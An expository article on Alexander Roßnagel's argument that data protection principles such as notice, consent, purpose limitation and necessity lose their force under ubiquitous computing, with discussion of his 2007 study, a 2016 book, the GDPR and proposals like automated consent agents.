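# Alexander Roßnagel on data protection in ubiquitous computing and an informatized everyday life

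## Roßnagel, the 2007 study and the law it examines

Alexander Roßnagel (born 1950) is a German professor of technology law and, since 2021, the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. He argues that data protection law loses its effectiveness once everyday objects collect data by themselves, because legislators designed it for the computer centres of the 1960s and 1970s. He made this argument at length in a study for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, *Datenschutz in einem informatisierten Alltag* ("Data Protection in an Informatized Everyday Life", 2007), and has returned to it since in lectures and books.

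Roßnagel comes from Mannheim. IxTheo's library catalogue entry, *Roßnagel, Alexander 1950-*, lists a work on fundamental rights and nuclear power stations and another on whether information technology is compatible with the constitution. At the University of Kassel he was a professor of public law, specializing in technology and environmental protection, and led a project group on designing technology that fits the constitution. In 2005 he was one of three founders of the university's research centre for information system design (ITeG). According to the University of Kassel's *Prof. Dr. jur. Alexander Roßnagel*, this work is based on the premise that a society shaped by technology can have freedom, democracy or legal certainty only if its technical systems also put them into effect.

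The parliament of Hesse elected Roßnagel data protection commissioner on 10 December 2020, initially for five years, and he took office on 1 March 2021. In a press release from Forum Privatheit, the privacy research network whose spokesman he was, he named the design of IT systems that respect data protection as one of his main aims in the post (*Alexander Roßnagel wird Datenschutzbeauftragter des Landes Hessen*, 2020). From 16 May to 31 December 2024 he also chaired the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, the Datenschutzkonferenz (2024). His first five years ended in February 2026, but a chart from his authority, the HBDI (2026), shows him still at its head on 20 August, by which time he had spent more than five years enforcing the body of law he had criticized.

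### Computing in the background

Ubiquitous computing is computing built into everyday objects and surroundings, where it works unnoticed. The American computer scientist Mark Weiser coined the phrase in the late 1980s. Ambient intelligence means surroundings that sense the people in them and adapt to their habits and wishes, such as a flat that learns when its tenant gets up and warms the bathroom in time. The Internet of Things consists of everyday objects with sensors and network connections that exchange data, such as an electricity meter that reports to the supplier or a car that reports to its manufacturer.

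The terms overlap, and a single heating system can fall under all of them. Its sensors sit out of sight in the rooms, it learns the household's routine, and it sends its readings to a remote server. Roßnagel mostly uses a German term for "ubiquitous data processing", which covers the whole field. The background operation matters most to a lawyer, because engineers want these systems to go unnoticed while the law is written for people who know what is going on.

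### The right and the rules

Data protection statutes are older than the constitutional right that now supports them. Hesse passed the world's first in 1970, and the Federal Data Protection Act followed in 1977. The census planned for 1983 would have required every household to fill in a questionnaire, and the census law allowed local authorities to correct their registers of residents with the answers. Citizens complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which halted the census in April, before it began. On 15 December 1983 the court accepted the census itself but struck down the rules that let the answers be passed to other authorities. A revised census followed in 1987.

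The judges argued that people who cannot tell what others know about them may stop doing things that could attract attention, such as going to political meetings, and that a democracy needs citizens to attend such meetings. They therefore derived a right to informational self-determination from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the free development of the personality. This is the right to decide on the disclosure and use of one's own personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. The state may restrict the right only where an overriding public interest requires it, and only through a statute that clearly specifies what the data are for.

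Outlining the ruling's effects in *Meilensteine durch Datenschutz-Entscheidungen*, Roßnagel (2023) calls this right the foundation of data protection. His slides in *Datenschutz in Forschung Lehre und Verwaltung* (Roßnagel, 2023) list it alongside an article of the Hessian constitution on the same right and Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects personal data.

Roßnagel dislikes one side effect of the ruling. The court had asked for a precise purpose in each area of law, so legislators wrote separate rules for nearly every area. In a Berlin lecture, *Modernes Datenschutzrecht in Europa* (2011), he said that well over 1,000 statutes contained data protection rules. The central provision for private companies had grown to 11 paragraphs and 1,429 words, in a law that is supposed to give rights to ordinary citizens. He wanted the rules made tidier and more readable,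 but he thought it more important to reform them to address the risks of newer technology, which tidying alone would not do.

The rules themselves start from a prohibition. A controller, the person or body that decides why and how personal data are processed and answers for it in law, may process them only if a statute permits it or the data subject, the person whom the data are about, consents. Around that starting point stand the principles that Roßnagel examines:

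- **Transparency** requires the controller to tell data subjects who is processing which data about them and why, and to answer when they ask.
- **Consent** is the data subject's free and informed agreement to a particular use of their data. A general agreement to whatever may come does not count.
- **Purpose limitation** requires the controller to fix the purpose before collecting the data, and rules out later uses that are incompatible with it.
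- **Necessity** allows the controller to process only the data that the purpose needs, and only for as long as it needs them.

Suppose a woman applies to her city's housing office for a subsidised flat in 1978. She fills in a paper form with her name, address, income and number of children, and a clerk types the answers into the machine at the municipal computer centre. The form states who is collecting the data and why, which meets the transparency requirement. A housing statute allows the office to ask these questions. The office needs her signed consent for anything further, such as passing her address to a private landlord, and she can refuse. Purpose limitation prevents the office from giving her income details to a mail-order firm. The necessity rule keeps questions about her religion off the form and requires the office to delete her record when it no longer needs it.

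She has little to do in this case. The office collects her data once, and she can read every item because she writes it down herself. If she later wants to know what the office has on file, she has only one office to ask, and an inspector who doubts its practice has only one computer centre to visit. The principles fit these conditions closely, and Roßnagel's account of what happened next is largely about how the conditions disappeared.

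### Three stages of data processing

In the Berlin lecture, Roßnagel divides the history of data processing into three stages. The housing office belongs to the first, when data were processed in computer centres, staff entered them by hand from forms, and the processing affected a small part of a person's life. As long as controllers used the data only for their original purpose, people usually knew where their data were. Legislators developed the principles of data protection for this stage, and he places the European Data Protection Directive in it too, although it dates from 1995. In his view, the personal computers that spread from the 1980s onward increased the risks without changing their nature.

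Worldwide networking brought the second stage, in which people moved a large part of their activities into what Roßnagel calls a virtual social space. Every action there leaves a trace that someone can evaluate, and data subjects can no longer control the collection of their data or its spread around the world. German legislators responded in the 1990s with special laws for online services. These tightened the requirements of transparency, purpose limitation and necessity, and added data minimisation, the aim of designing systems to use as little personal data as possible, or none. Roßnagel does not object to the content of these laws, but he considers their reach too limited, because German statutes apply only in Germany and the data also go abroad.

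The third stage brings data processing into the physical world. The lecture lists its forerunners as of 2011: radio tags on goods, biometrics, communicating sensors, the mobile internet, satellite positioning and the many computer systems in cars. Engineers were also working on energy networks that would record and control consumption in homes and offices. The computer centre held data about a small part of a person's life, and the internet covers whatever a person does online. Third-stage processing can in principle cover every area of life completely.

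Roßnagel treats this third stage as new, rather than as more of the internet, because people cannot avoid it. An internet user can still avoid the virtual social space and, as he puts it, pull the plug. That may be inconvenient, but the data stop when the user stops using the device. In the third stage, the data come from walking down a street, driving or heating a room. Avoiding this would mean giving up those activities, and nobody can withdraw from the physical world. He concludes that the problem becomes radically sharper and its solution "existential".

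The contrast is probably too sharp. By 2011 a person who stayed off the internet was already giving up a lot, and the lecture's wording, that one can "at least still" get away, partly reflects this. People can also avoid several of the forerunners. The owner of a phone can turn off satellite positioning, and no one has to buy a networked heating system. The argument is strongest where the sensors belong to somebody else. A passenger in a networked car, a guest in a networked flat and an employee in an office that records its power use have no device of their own to switch off, and they may not know that there is anything to ask about.

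Roßnagel says the later stages have not replaced the earlier ones, and each of the three needs its own reforms. Huge databases of the first kind were still growing in 2011, including a state store of employees' pay records and the files of credit agencies and address dealers. When controllers ignore a sound rule, the law has an enforcement problem, and more inspectors or higher fines may help. The third stage, ubiquitous computing, is different because, he argues, it also creates a conceptual problem, in which the rule itself stops being effective. In his view, notices and consent cannot keep pace with unnoticed processing, and purpose limitation and necessity conflict with what the systems are for. If he is right, following the old principles perfectly would either leave people unprotected or make the technology useless.

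### The study and the texts around it

This conceptual claim is the main thesis of the 2007 study. The Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to Germany's Social Democrats, published the 224-page work in Berlin, in its series on media and technology policy. The title's "informatized" everyday life is one in which information technology has become part of ordinary objects and routines. Roßnagel classed the federal act and the 1995 directive, both then in force, as first-stage law, and the online rules of the 1990s applied alongside them. Most of the technology the study discussed had not yet arrived. Apple sold its first iPhone that summer, and few homes had any networked object apart from a computer. The study was therefore largely a forecast, written to give legislators time to respond.

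He had been pressing for reform for some years by then. With the computer scientist Andreas Pfitzmann and Hansjürgen Garstka, then Berlin's data protection commissioner, he wrote a report on modernising the whole of German data protection law. The Federal Ministry of the Interior commissioned it, according to a text in the Bundestag's web archive (2011). Roßnagel dates the report to 2001, while the Bundestag text gives 2002. Ten years later he told his Berlin audience that the need it described had not shrunk and that everything had got worse. In a 2004 essay he looked ahead to data protection in 2015, in a world of ubiquitous computing, and in 2007 he published articles on the same theme alongside the study.

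The fullest later treatment of the question is *Datenschutzrecht 2016 „Smart“ genug für die Zukunft?* (Roßnagel, Geminn and colleagues, 2016), a book Roßnagel wrote with Christian Geminn, Silke Jandt and Philipp Richter. By then they could study actual products rather than forerunners. They examine networked cars, homes and health devices, as well as the use of big data to build profiles of people from many sources and to predict their behaviour. For each they ask what risks arise, whether the law in force contains them, where it falls short and what should change. A further chapter applies the same questions to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted only weeks before Roßnagel signed the foreword in May 2016. The book deals mainly with private companies and treats the state's use of such data only in passing.

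The foreword also defines a "regulatory deficit" as a case where rules are missing or are inadequate to solve a problem. Adequacy is judged against the constitution, primarily the right to informational self-determination, but also the secrecy of telecommunications, freedom of action, equal treatment and the principles of democracy and the rule of law. Roßnagel and colleagues may therefore find a deficit even where a company complies with every statute. The definition covers predicted problems as well as existing ones, which suits a field where technology changes faster than legislation, but it makes some of their findings dependent on the accuracy of those predictions. In 2016 they concluded overall that the existing rules were not sufficiently prepared for smart everyday technology and big data, and that legislators urgently needed to adapt them to the risks.

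## Why notice and consent stop working

Consent is valid only if the person giving it knows what they are agreeing to. Transparency normally also requires the controller to collect data directly from the data subject, explain the collection beforehand and notify the person when it stores something new. In the 2016 book, Roßnagel and colleagues argue that all these requirements become hard to meet once objects collect the data. They cite the 2007 study for the general argument and the computer scientist Marc Langheinrich for several practical points.

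### The limits of notice

The book calls some of the limits subjective because they lie in the person. Data processing in everyday life will multiply far beyond what anyone can attend to, and constant notices would defeat the purpose of having it run in the background. In the Berlin lecture, Roßnagel spoke of a thousand notices a day, which nobody would put up with, while the book refers to hundreds. Neither number is a measurement, but the argument would hold with a much lower one. If the law insisted on the notices anyway, the four authors expect people to become less attentive, much as many internet users now click away cookie banners unread. Most everyday objects, such as a pressure sensor under a floor, also lack a display on which to show a notice.

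Other limits, which the book calls objective, apply however patiently people read notices. When a sensor collects data, the controller often cannot tell whether they are personal. For example, a motion sensor in a stairwell might register that somebody passed at 7:42. The reading cannot be linked to a particular tenant until someone combines it with the log of an electronic door lock. By then, according to the book, it is no longer possible to notify her. This is slightly overstated, since a controller who can link the reading to a tenant may well know her address. But the controller can no longer notify her in advance, and consent depends on advance notice.

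Purposes can also change after data is collected, sometimes in ways nobody foresaw. Other people's mobile devices pick up data by accident, and one object may use another's display or sensor readings. A notice written at installation would therefore soon be wrong.

The right to ask what data is held about you helps less than it used to. An applicant for a flat in 1978 could have asked the housing office for her file and read her own address and income in it. A person who asks the operator of a sensor network gets condensed readings and statistical patterns that mean something only inside the application that uses them. Often the operator can only presume that a record concerns the person asking. The volume of data can also be an obstacle. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems received more than 1,200 pages when he asked Facebook for his data. The right of access can even lead to more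 data being stored, because a network that would otherwise discard its readings would have to keep them all to be able to pick out one person's data on request.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has also warned that sensor networks will push the principles of data protection to their limits unless someone finds adequate means of ensuring compliance. On this view, better tools might be enough, whereas Roßnagel considers the problem conceptual.

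Roßnagel still wants transparency. The book proposes that controllers explain a system's structure in a privacy statement that anyone can consult at any time, instead of trying to announce each item of data. For networked cars, it suggests at least three layers of information. A website would hold the general information, a display would show when a function is switched on, and the dashboard would indicate which services are in use during the drive, with details on request. In a networked home, the explanation should come when a new person encounters the system or when its functions change. It should use simple examples and start with the most invasive practices, such as transferring data outside Europe.

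This would be much easier to live with than hundreds of notices, but it would tell people less, since someone who understands how a house works still does not know what it has recorded about them. A useful explanation would also have to cover what a company can infer as well as what it measures. The book gives the example of electricity readings taken at short intervals, which can reveal what a household is watching on television. Even a technically experienced customer might not guess that this is possible.

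### How consent loses its force

Legislators intended statutes to be the normal basis for processing personal data, with consent filling the gaps. Roßnagel and colleagues find that in practice consent has become the norm. Processing has become so complex that legislators struggle to write precise permissions, and companies turn to consent instead. Some advisers recommend it "for legal certainty" without checking whether a statute already allows the processing.

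A statute can name who is responsible, fix the purposes, limit the data to what is necessary and make permission depend on technical safeguards. A consent form seldom does all this, and what counts as necessary often remains unclear or serves only the company. The book says that in practice people agree to the form without scrutiny to avoid being overwhelmed, although consent is supposed to be an exercise of self-determination.

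Ubiquitous computing makes this worse, first by increasing the number of consents required. A contract covers the data that a customer's own service needs. Each controller would have to obtain consent for each use of any other data, and the authors expect this to overwhelm both the companies and the people they ask.

The form of consent was a second obstacle in 2016, because German law generally required it in writing or in an equivalent electronic form. Online services could use a simpler procedure that the provider logged, but the authors thought even this was impractical for the countless small interactions between a person and nearby sensors. Nobody can press a confirmation button for every step across a room. The GDPR has largely removed this obstacle. As the German jurist Tinnefeld (2018) explains in *Die selbstbestimmte Einwilligung* ("Self-Determined Consent"), any unmistakable declaration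 is now enough, including a spoken one or a mouse click. The controller must still prove that it received one, which is hard when someone merely walked past.

Customers could avoid repeated requests for consent by signing a framework contract that sets out general purposes, after which the system would run without interrupting them. The authors expect consent to survive mainly in this form, which they regard as a further loss of control because a person who agrees to general purposes decides very little. They think consent will lose its meaning entirely for spontaneous contacts between devices, which nobody can list in advance.

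Even a well-informed customer may have no real choice. Platforms, networks and basic services have to work the same way for everyone, so users can only accept the conditions or stay away. The book calls consent here an empty formalism. It says the same of other applications where the provider has much more knowledge and power than the customer. Its examples from networked cars show that the pressure to consent can be ordinary. An insurer offers a discount only to drivers who transmit their driving data. Remote maintenance requires the owner to give the manufacturer or garage access to the car's operating data, and a traffic service needs the car's location.

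When judging whether consent is voluntary, lawyers usually look for pressure from a person or an organisation, such as an employer who asks staff to sign. Roßnagel and colleagues add the pressure that builds as people come to depend on technical support that cannot work without their data, for example when navigation services replace maps and the user's own sense of direction. Refusing becomes steadily harder even though the controller forces nobody, partly because many services are free and people who do without them risk exclusion. This describes well how many people came to accept smartphones, but it is harder to turn into a legal test, because nearly every useful product creates some dependence and a court would have to decide how much makes consent involuntary.

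Most people want these applications and will have to accept that a system that adapts to their habits needs data about those habits. The authors think the old principles would probably still work where somebody imposes such a system on people, which narrows the book's argument. But a networked home or car also records people who neither wanted the system nor had it imposed on them by anyone in particular.

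### Guests, delivery workers and passengers

An owner who agrees to the terms of a heating system or a voice assistant agrees only for herself. The book lists others whom a networked home may record: housemates, guests, the postman, delivery workers, domestic help, the landlord and maintenance staff. A car may record passengers and drivers who don't own it. Most of these people were absent when the owner set the system up. In 2016 the authors found no duty to put up a sign for people about to enter the range of a home's sensors, and they doubted that a sign could describe the processing accurately.

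In an invented example, a flat contains 20 networked devices, each with three controllers: the manufacturer, the app provider and a company that analyses the data. If five friends came to dinner, each would have to make 60 consent decisions, or 300 in total. At one minute per decision, each guest would spend an hour deciding before dinner. If every controller pursued two purposes and asked for consent to each separately, the total would rise to 600.

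The calculation assumes that all 20 devices record visitors, and some, such as a fridge, may not. The host could also print everything on one sheet and ask for one signature, but that would be blanket consent again, given by an arriving guest who might find it awkward to refuse.

In a car, it can be unclear who should ask for consent. The manufacturer determines which functions exist, the platform operator determines which services the car can reach, and the service provider determines which data it needs. The owner, who may be an employer or a rental company, selects the services and their basic settings, and the driver can perhaps turn some of them off for a journey. Drivers and owners can be controllers and data subjects at once, as in the book's dashcam example. The book proposes passing the duty to inform along this chain, with the seller explaining the system to the buyer, the owner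 to the driver, and the driver to the passengers.

Data protection law also exempts processing for purely personal or family purposes, an exemption the GDPR has kept. It spares people from having to run their households like companies. Roßnagel sees a problem when household devices record guests and tradespeople, because a host who relies on the exemption doesn't have to notify them or get their consent. The exemption does not cover professional work done at home. It would not normally cover a company that analyses the recordings for its own purposes either, but the guest has no dealings with that company and may not know its name.

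Some visitors could not freely refuse even if someone asked for their consent. The authors imagine an employee whose boss invites him to dinner in a networked home. He dislikes the technology but will probably go in. A courier who turned back at every doorbell camera would leave parcels undelivered and have to explain why.

### The defence of consent and the GDPR

Tinnefeld defends consent as an expression of human dignity. She traces it to the human rights established in Europe after 1945, when the law came to recognise that every person's will counts. In her view, processing that completely bypasses the data subject and has no legitimate basis is without limits, and she compares it with the Nazi state. She doubts that employees and patients always decide freely, and asks whether their signatures mainly ratify one-sided arrangements. She considers mandatory rules for such relationships,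 and would not accept consent as voluntary where a person is at an informational disadvantage. She still wants to keep consent, but under stricter conditions.

The GDPR contains many of these conditions:

- The data subject must at least know who the controller is and what it wants the data for.
- Consent must relate to one or more specific purposes, and the request must stand out clearly from other contract terms.
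- Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count.
- The data subject may withdraw consent at any time, and the controller must say so beforehand.
- Sensitive data, such as health data or biometric data used to identify a person, require explicit consent, and member states may tighten this rule or exclude consent altogether.

The regulation also discourages tying, where a company makes a service depend on consent to processing that the service does not need. Roßnagel and colleagues had complained that there was no such rule for networked cars. Tinnefeld expects it to affect most online services that offer their product in return for data. The rule is softer than a ban, because it only requires anyone judging whether consent was free to take "utmost account" of such a condition.

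These rules answer part of the criticism by making consent forms clearer and giving authorities a reason to reject consent that a company has extracted. But Tinnefeld's examples are a bank granting a loan, a doctor treating a patient and an employer installing cameras. In each, the two parties know of each other and there is a moment when one can ask the other. The stricter conditions do not create such a moment in a stairwell full of sensors. They also make asking more work, because each of the 300 consents in the invented flat would now need its own purpose and a way to withdraw it.

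The EU's data protection authorities addressed this difficulty before the GDPR, in a September 2014 opinion on the Internet of Things by their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party. The opinion covered wearable devices, self-tracking and home automation. The Working Party conceded that the usual ways of obtaining consent may produce only "low-quality" consent, because people lack information or cannot express finer preferences, but it still named consent as the legal basis on which companies should mainly rely. It asked for finer choices and suggested that a device could carry a printed code describing its sensors and their purposes. The authorities therefore agreed with much of Roßnagel's diagnosis, but their remedy was better consent. They also told device users to inform the people around them and respect any wish not to be recorded, which left bystanders dependent on the users'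 courtesy.

### Opting in by use and the "alter ego"

Roßnagel and colleagues would rely less on consent. Legislators could exclude it for certain kinds of data or for employment, or allow it only for a limited time. Companies whose business depends on data could be required to disclose how they intend to market the data before asking for consent. Roßnagel and colleagues would also apply competition law to ready-made consent texts. A text would count as unfair if it served purposes unrelated to the promised service, and the standard could be stricter for companies with a larger market share. That makes sense for take-it-or-leave-it terms, because customers would no longer have to detect the unfairness alone.

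The book proposes a simpler form of agreement for voluntary use. Someone who chooses to use a system that supports or extends their own abilities would count as having opted in. In return, the system would need protective functions that the user can select and configure. For example, a person who puts on a fitness band would permit it to measure her pulse, and could set it to keep the readings on the device.

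Treating use as consent fits awkwardly with the authors' own criticism. If dependence and take-it-or-leave-it terms make a signature involuntary, putting on the band shows even less about what the wearer wants. The settings therefore have to provide the missing choice, which they do only if they offer real options and people change them. The proposal could satisfy the GDPR where use clearly signals agreement to a known purpose. But entering a friend's flat doesn't clearly signal agreement, and a guest has no access to the settings.

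The more ambitious substitute is a device that decides on a person's behalf. Objects that collect data would emit a signal, and the person's device would receive it and read the matching privacy statement. It would compare the statement with preferences its owner set earlier, then consent or refuse. In doubtful cases it could warn the owner and display the statement or read it aloud, in a language of the owner's choice. The owner would also decide how often it may interrupt. The book calls this trusted system an "alter ego" and says it should also object to processing and demand deletion. A graduate research group at the universities of Darmstadt and Kassel was already studying the idea.

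Buchmann's lecture slides, *Datenschutz im Netz* ("Data Protection on the Net"), list visual markings, radio tags with electronic warnings at sensitive places, and radio beacons as ways of giving notice. He adds that a machine should ideally be able to evaluate the notice, and points to P3P as the model. Roßnagel also pointed to P3P in Berlin, where he spoke of a "P3P-like" client.

In 2002, the World Wide Web Consortium recommended a standard called P3P, the Platform for Privacy Preferences. A website published its privacy policy in a form that software could read, and the browser compared it with the user's settings. Microsoft's Internet Explorer used a shortened version of the policy to decide which cookies to block, but other browsers made little use of P3P. Many sites entered codes that got their cookies accepted, whether or not the codes were true. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon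 University checked 33,139 websites in 2010, they found errors in the short policies of 11,176, about a third. Microsoft later dropped the standard, and the consortium declared it obsolete in 2018.

P3P's matching software worked well enough, but nobody made websites take part or punished false statements. To address the lack of participation, the book would oblige providers and manufacturers to offer and disclose standard interfaces. It would leave the details to industry self-regulation, however, which is roughly where P3P came from. An alter ego would also be only as reliable as the signals it received, and it could not detect a sensor that sent none. Germany has since tried something similar for cookies. Since April 2025, an ordinance has allowed officially recognised services to manage a user's choices, but websites do not have to cooperate.

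Whether automated consent is still informed depends on how much the owner decided beforehand. Under the GDPR's recitals, choosing technical settings for an online service can count as consent, which helps the proposal. But the data subject must also know the controller and the purpose, and Tinnefeld insists that consent must not become a blanket permission and that technology must not determine its purpose. A setting such as "allow temperature readings that the system deletes within an hour" comes fairly close to a decision, while "allow whatever shops usually do" does not. For health data, the requirement of explicit consent would be even harder to meet. The alter ego is on firmer legal ground as a device for refusing consent than for giving it, because nobody needs to be informed in order to refuse.

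It would be a real advance for bystanders, because it is the only one of these substitutes that lets a guest or passenger answer without being the system's customer. But the system must also be able to act on a refusal. A thermostat could perhaps discard a few readings, but a camera that has to leave out one guest among five must first recognise her, and would then process more data about her than before. It might have to switch off, against the wishes of a host who bought it to watch the door. Small children, and anyone who has left the device at home, would send no refusal, and a system that treated their silence as permission would be assuming consent, as a pre-ticked box does.

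## Why purpose limitation and necessity stop working

A controller with valid consent or a statutory basis must still keep to the purpose it fixed and process only the data that purpose requires. Both limits apply whether or not anyone has read a notice, so they could protect the guest or the courier when consent does not. In the 2016 book, however, Roßnagel and colleagues argue that ubiquitous computing undermines these limits too, because its systems collect data before anyone can say what the data are for.

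### Sensing first and selecting afterwards

Purpose limitation lets people reveal different things in different roles. A patient can tell her doctor about a drinking problem because the doctor may not pass it on to her employer. The rule also restricts storing data in case they prove useful and compiling comprehensive profiles. These protections require a narrow purpose that is set before the data are collected, as the Constitutional Court demanded in 1983.

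A system that assists people unnoticed has to store data before it can sort them by purpose. Roßnagel and colleagues compare it with the human senses. Someone who walks into a kitchen takes in the whole room and only then notices the pan boiling over. Sensors that extend a person's senses likewise have to register everything around them first.

Suppose a tenant buys a motion sensor to switch on the light in her hall. Her heating system starts using the same readings to learn when she gets up, and her alarm uses them to detect burglars. Later her elderly father moves in, and a care app finds the sensor on the network and uses it to detect falls. A single reading now serves four purposes. Three of them reuse data collected for the light, and one of those, detecting falls, did not exist as a purpose when she installed the sensor. If each change of purpose required new consent, requests would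 keep interrupting the residents, even though the technology is meant to save them effort.

The provider could avoid this by declaring one purpose, such as "assisting the residents", but that would justify collecting almost anything. The authors therefore ask whether a precisely defined purpose can still limit what processing is lawful. Safeguards that rely on one, such as separate databases and access rights for each purpose, are also hard to maintain when the applications must share data to work.

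Still, four purposes fit on one page, and the tenant could accept or reject each one. Having many purposes makes the law harder to apply, but the conceptual problem begins only when systems generate new uses automatically.

### Profiles and disputed events

A system that learns from its users has to build profiles of them. In the Berlin lecture, Roßnagel said that such systems would do this in the user's interest and contrary to purpose limitation. A driver may be glad that her car knows her preferred temperature and usual route, but not that an advertiser knows them. German law in 2016 generally treated profiling as an impermissible change of purpose, and according to the book, no rules distinguished welcome profiles from threatening ones.

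Citing the 2007 study, the authors count a profile as unwanted if the person does not know about it or has not consented to it, or if it serves a purpose other than the agreed one. The last criterion is purpose limitation itself, so they rely on the principle to draw a distinction that it supposedly can no longer draw. A profile can also be both welcome and dangerous. A heating schedule that saves energy would also show a burglar when the flat is empty, so he would no longer have to watch the house.

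Purposes can also change long after collection, when people disagree about a past event. If the objects in a room have recorded their surroundings, someone could combine the records to reconstruct what happened. According to the book, people may then feel obliged, or be obliged, to hand over their objects' data in the family, in the neighbourhood, at work or in court. No controller has to plan this. An employee whose desk lamp could confirm that he was in the office may find it hard to refuse, because refusing would look like an admission.

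### What electricity readings reveal

Data collected for a harmless purpose, such as electricity meter readings, can reveal a lot about a household. In experiments that the book cites, researchers used readings taken at short intervals to recognise a household's appliances and even the video that was playing. Many televisions draw more power for a bright picture than for a dark one, so a film produces its own pattern of rises and falls in consumption, which software can compare with those of known films.

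The supplier may have collected the electricity readings only to help the customer save energy, but a different analysis of the same figures is enough to reveal her viewing. In 2016 electricity metering was the only part of the networked home with its own data protection rules, but the authors point out that these rules protected the readings only while they stayed within the regulated area.

The necessity rule works quite well in this example if the purpose is narrow. A meter that reports every two seconds sends 43,200 readings a day, and one that reports every quarter of an hour sends 96. An ordinary bill needs only the total for the billing period, so the rule forbids the detailed readings. It no longer forbids them when the customer orders a service that identifies which appliance wastes power, because that service needs them.

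### Objects that remember

Since the purpose determines which data count as necessary, a vague purpose also weakens the necessity rule. Sensors that must be ready at any moment are almost always on, and an application that draws on data from many others has no obvious limit to the data it needs.

Roßnagel's most persuasive case is the object that serves as a memory. The book describes hypothetical objects that log their own history, as a tachograph does in a lorry, so that their owners can always find them. Comparing several logs would show which objects, and so which owners, were together. People might use these logs to supplement their patchy memory. Nobody knows what they will want to recall, so all the data count as necessary, and for a very long time. In ten years, a woman might want to know who sat next to her at a wedding. The book's argument comes from an essay Roßnagel published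 in 2008.

A record is necessary if the controller cannot achieve the purpose without it. When the purpose is to recall anything the user may later want to recall, every record meets this test. Roßnagel rightly says that the necessity principle "runs empty" here. It still applies, but the user's purpose is so broad that the principle no longer excludes any record.

Much of what people want from such a memory requires little data. Finding lost keys requires only the keys' last position, so a tag on the key ring could overwrite each position with the next and store one record instead of thousands. The limit on data volume disappears only when people want to be able to recall anything at all.

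Even that wish is the user's, not that of the company storing her records. The company only has to keep them safe and return them when she asks, which requires no advertising profile. Purpose limitation can therefore still restrict what the company does with the records, even when necessity no longer limits how many it holds. In Berlin, Roßnagel himself moved in this direction. Where narrow purposes and strict necessity reach their limits, he wanted purpose limitation to concentrate on preventing misuse, and necessity on rules for deletion. This helps the user more than the other wedding guests, who would remain in her records for years.

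### Pseudonyms and the case against minimisation

Ideally, data minimisation would make these questions unnecessary, since a system that holds no personal data has none to misuse. One common method is to replace names with pseudonyms. On a website a user can type an invented name, but a camera or microphone records the person directly. Even floor plates that measure only pressure can reveal who is walking on them, because software can learn to recognise people by their gait. In a building that tracks its users under pseudonyms, an observer can identify them by the places they use most. A pseudonym recorded at the same desk every working day probably belongs to the person whose desk it is. Pseudonyms still make a stolen data set harder to exploit, but they hide little from an operator who knows the building.

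Some critics reject data minimisation as an aim. Scientific advisers to President Obama recommended in 2014 that policy should focus more on how organisations use big data and less on its collection. In November 2016 Chancellor Angela Merkel said that data minimisation could no longer be the general guideline for new products. Critics usually argue that valuable uses of data often emerge only after collection, so a company that collects little data will discover few of them.

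Roßnagel and colleagues accept part of this, writing that the support people want often requires large amounts of data stored over a long period. But they do not conclude that the law should leave collection unregulated, and the electricity meter example suggests they are right. A rule about use works only if somebody notices the misuse, but if the meter never sends the readings, nobody can use them to work out which television programme a household watched.

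### Exceptions by sector

Despite this diagnosis, the authors insist that legislators should on no account loosen purpose limitation in general. They regard it as a central instrument of data protection and see no reason to relax it for conventional processing just because some applications have purposes that are hard to define. If legislators want to allow an application that needs a broad purpose, they should write an exception for that application and compensate for it with wider rights to information, an effective right to object or specific technical safeguards.

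For networked cars, a statute would specify which data the car may hold only momentarily, which it may store for a time, and whether it may store them anonymously, under a pseudonym or by name. Consent forms and contract terms could not permit more. The statute could also let investigators of serious accidents read data on the car's condition just before the crash.

The authors reject a home version of the car crash recorder, although it might show who was in a flat at the time of a killing. It would have to cover much longer periods than a crash recorder, in the place where people are most private, and a culprit could defeat its face recognition with a mask. The exceptions treat the same kind of recording differently in a car and in a bedroom, which a general rule could not do.

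This approach would add more special law, and Roßnagel had already found in his Berlin lecture that there was far too much of it. Legislators would also have to update the exceptions as new products appeared.

### Processing without targeted personal reference

The second part of the solution is a separate set of rules for personal data that a system handles only for technical reasons, when whoever runs it has no interest in whom the data concern. Roßnagel, Pfitzmann and Garstka had already proposed this in their 2001 report. For example, a radio-tag reader at a shop door picks up every tag within range, including the one in a customer's library book, although the shop is looking only for unpaid goods. In an ad hoc network, where nearby devices pass on each other's messages, every device handles strangers' data that its owner does not want to read.

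Under this regime the controller would not have to notify people in advance. People could not demand access to single records during the short time they exist, so the controller would not need to keep logs just to answer requests. A published statement would explain how the system works.

In return, the controller would have to:

- keep the data to the minimum that the function requires;
- use them strictly for that function and protect them against any other use;
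- delete them immediately after processing.

A ban on using the data for anything else would support these duties. If a controller broke the conditions, the ordinary rules would apply to it retroactively. For example, a shop that kept the tag numbers to recognise returning customers would have been in breach of its duty to notify them since the first reading.

Someone walking past a sensor is better off if her data are deleted immediately. She loses a right of access that she would hardly have used, and no record survives for anyone to demand in a later dispute. But immediate deletion makes supervision harder because it also destroys the evidence of what the system did with the data. An inspector would have to examine how the system works.

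Controllers might also call too much of their processing "technical". The Constitutional Court has faced this problem in cases about the state. It has held that authorities do not interfere with informational self-determination if they collect data untargeted, for purely technical reasons, and delete them immediately, without a trace and without any interest in them. In December 2018 the court declined to apply this to police scanners that compare number plates with wanted lists. The scanners deleted non-matching plates almost immediately, but the police had wanted to check every plate. By that standard the shop door is a borderline case, since the shop wants to check everyone who leaves, while the ad hoc network easily qualifies as technical.

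The GDPR has no such category, although it does not require controllers to identify people just to comply with it. Even if legislators created one, it would cover only data that the system discards. Learned heating schedules, drivers' profiles and stored memories are deliberately tied to particular people, and the proposed sector exceptions are the only proposal that covers them.

### The GDPR's test of compatible purposes

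The GDPR keeps purpose limitation but lets a controller reuse data for a new purpose compatible with the original one. The controller must consider the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, whether the data are sensitive, the possible consequences for the data subject and the safeguards in place. These criteria come from a 2013 proposal by the Article 29 Working Party.

Roßnagel and colleagues welcome guidance of this kind but think the test leaves far too much open. The 1995 directive also required only compatibility, but national legislators decided which uses were compatible. Under the GDPR, the controller decides first and a court may check later. The regulation does not specify how many criteria a new use must satisfy, and they fear that a controller could use the criteria to justify any reuse. The result also depends on how narrowly the controller described the original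 purpose, so controllers have a reason to describe it broadly.

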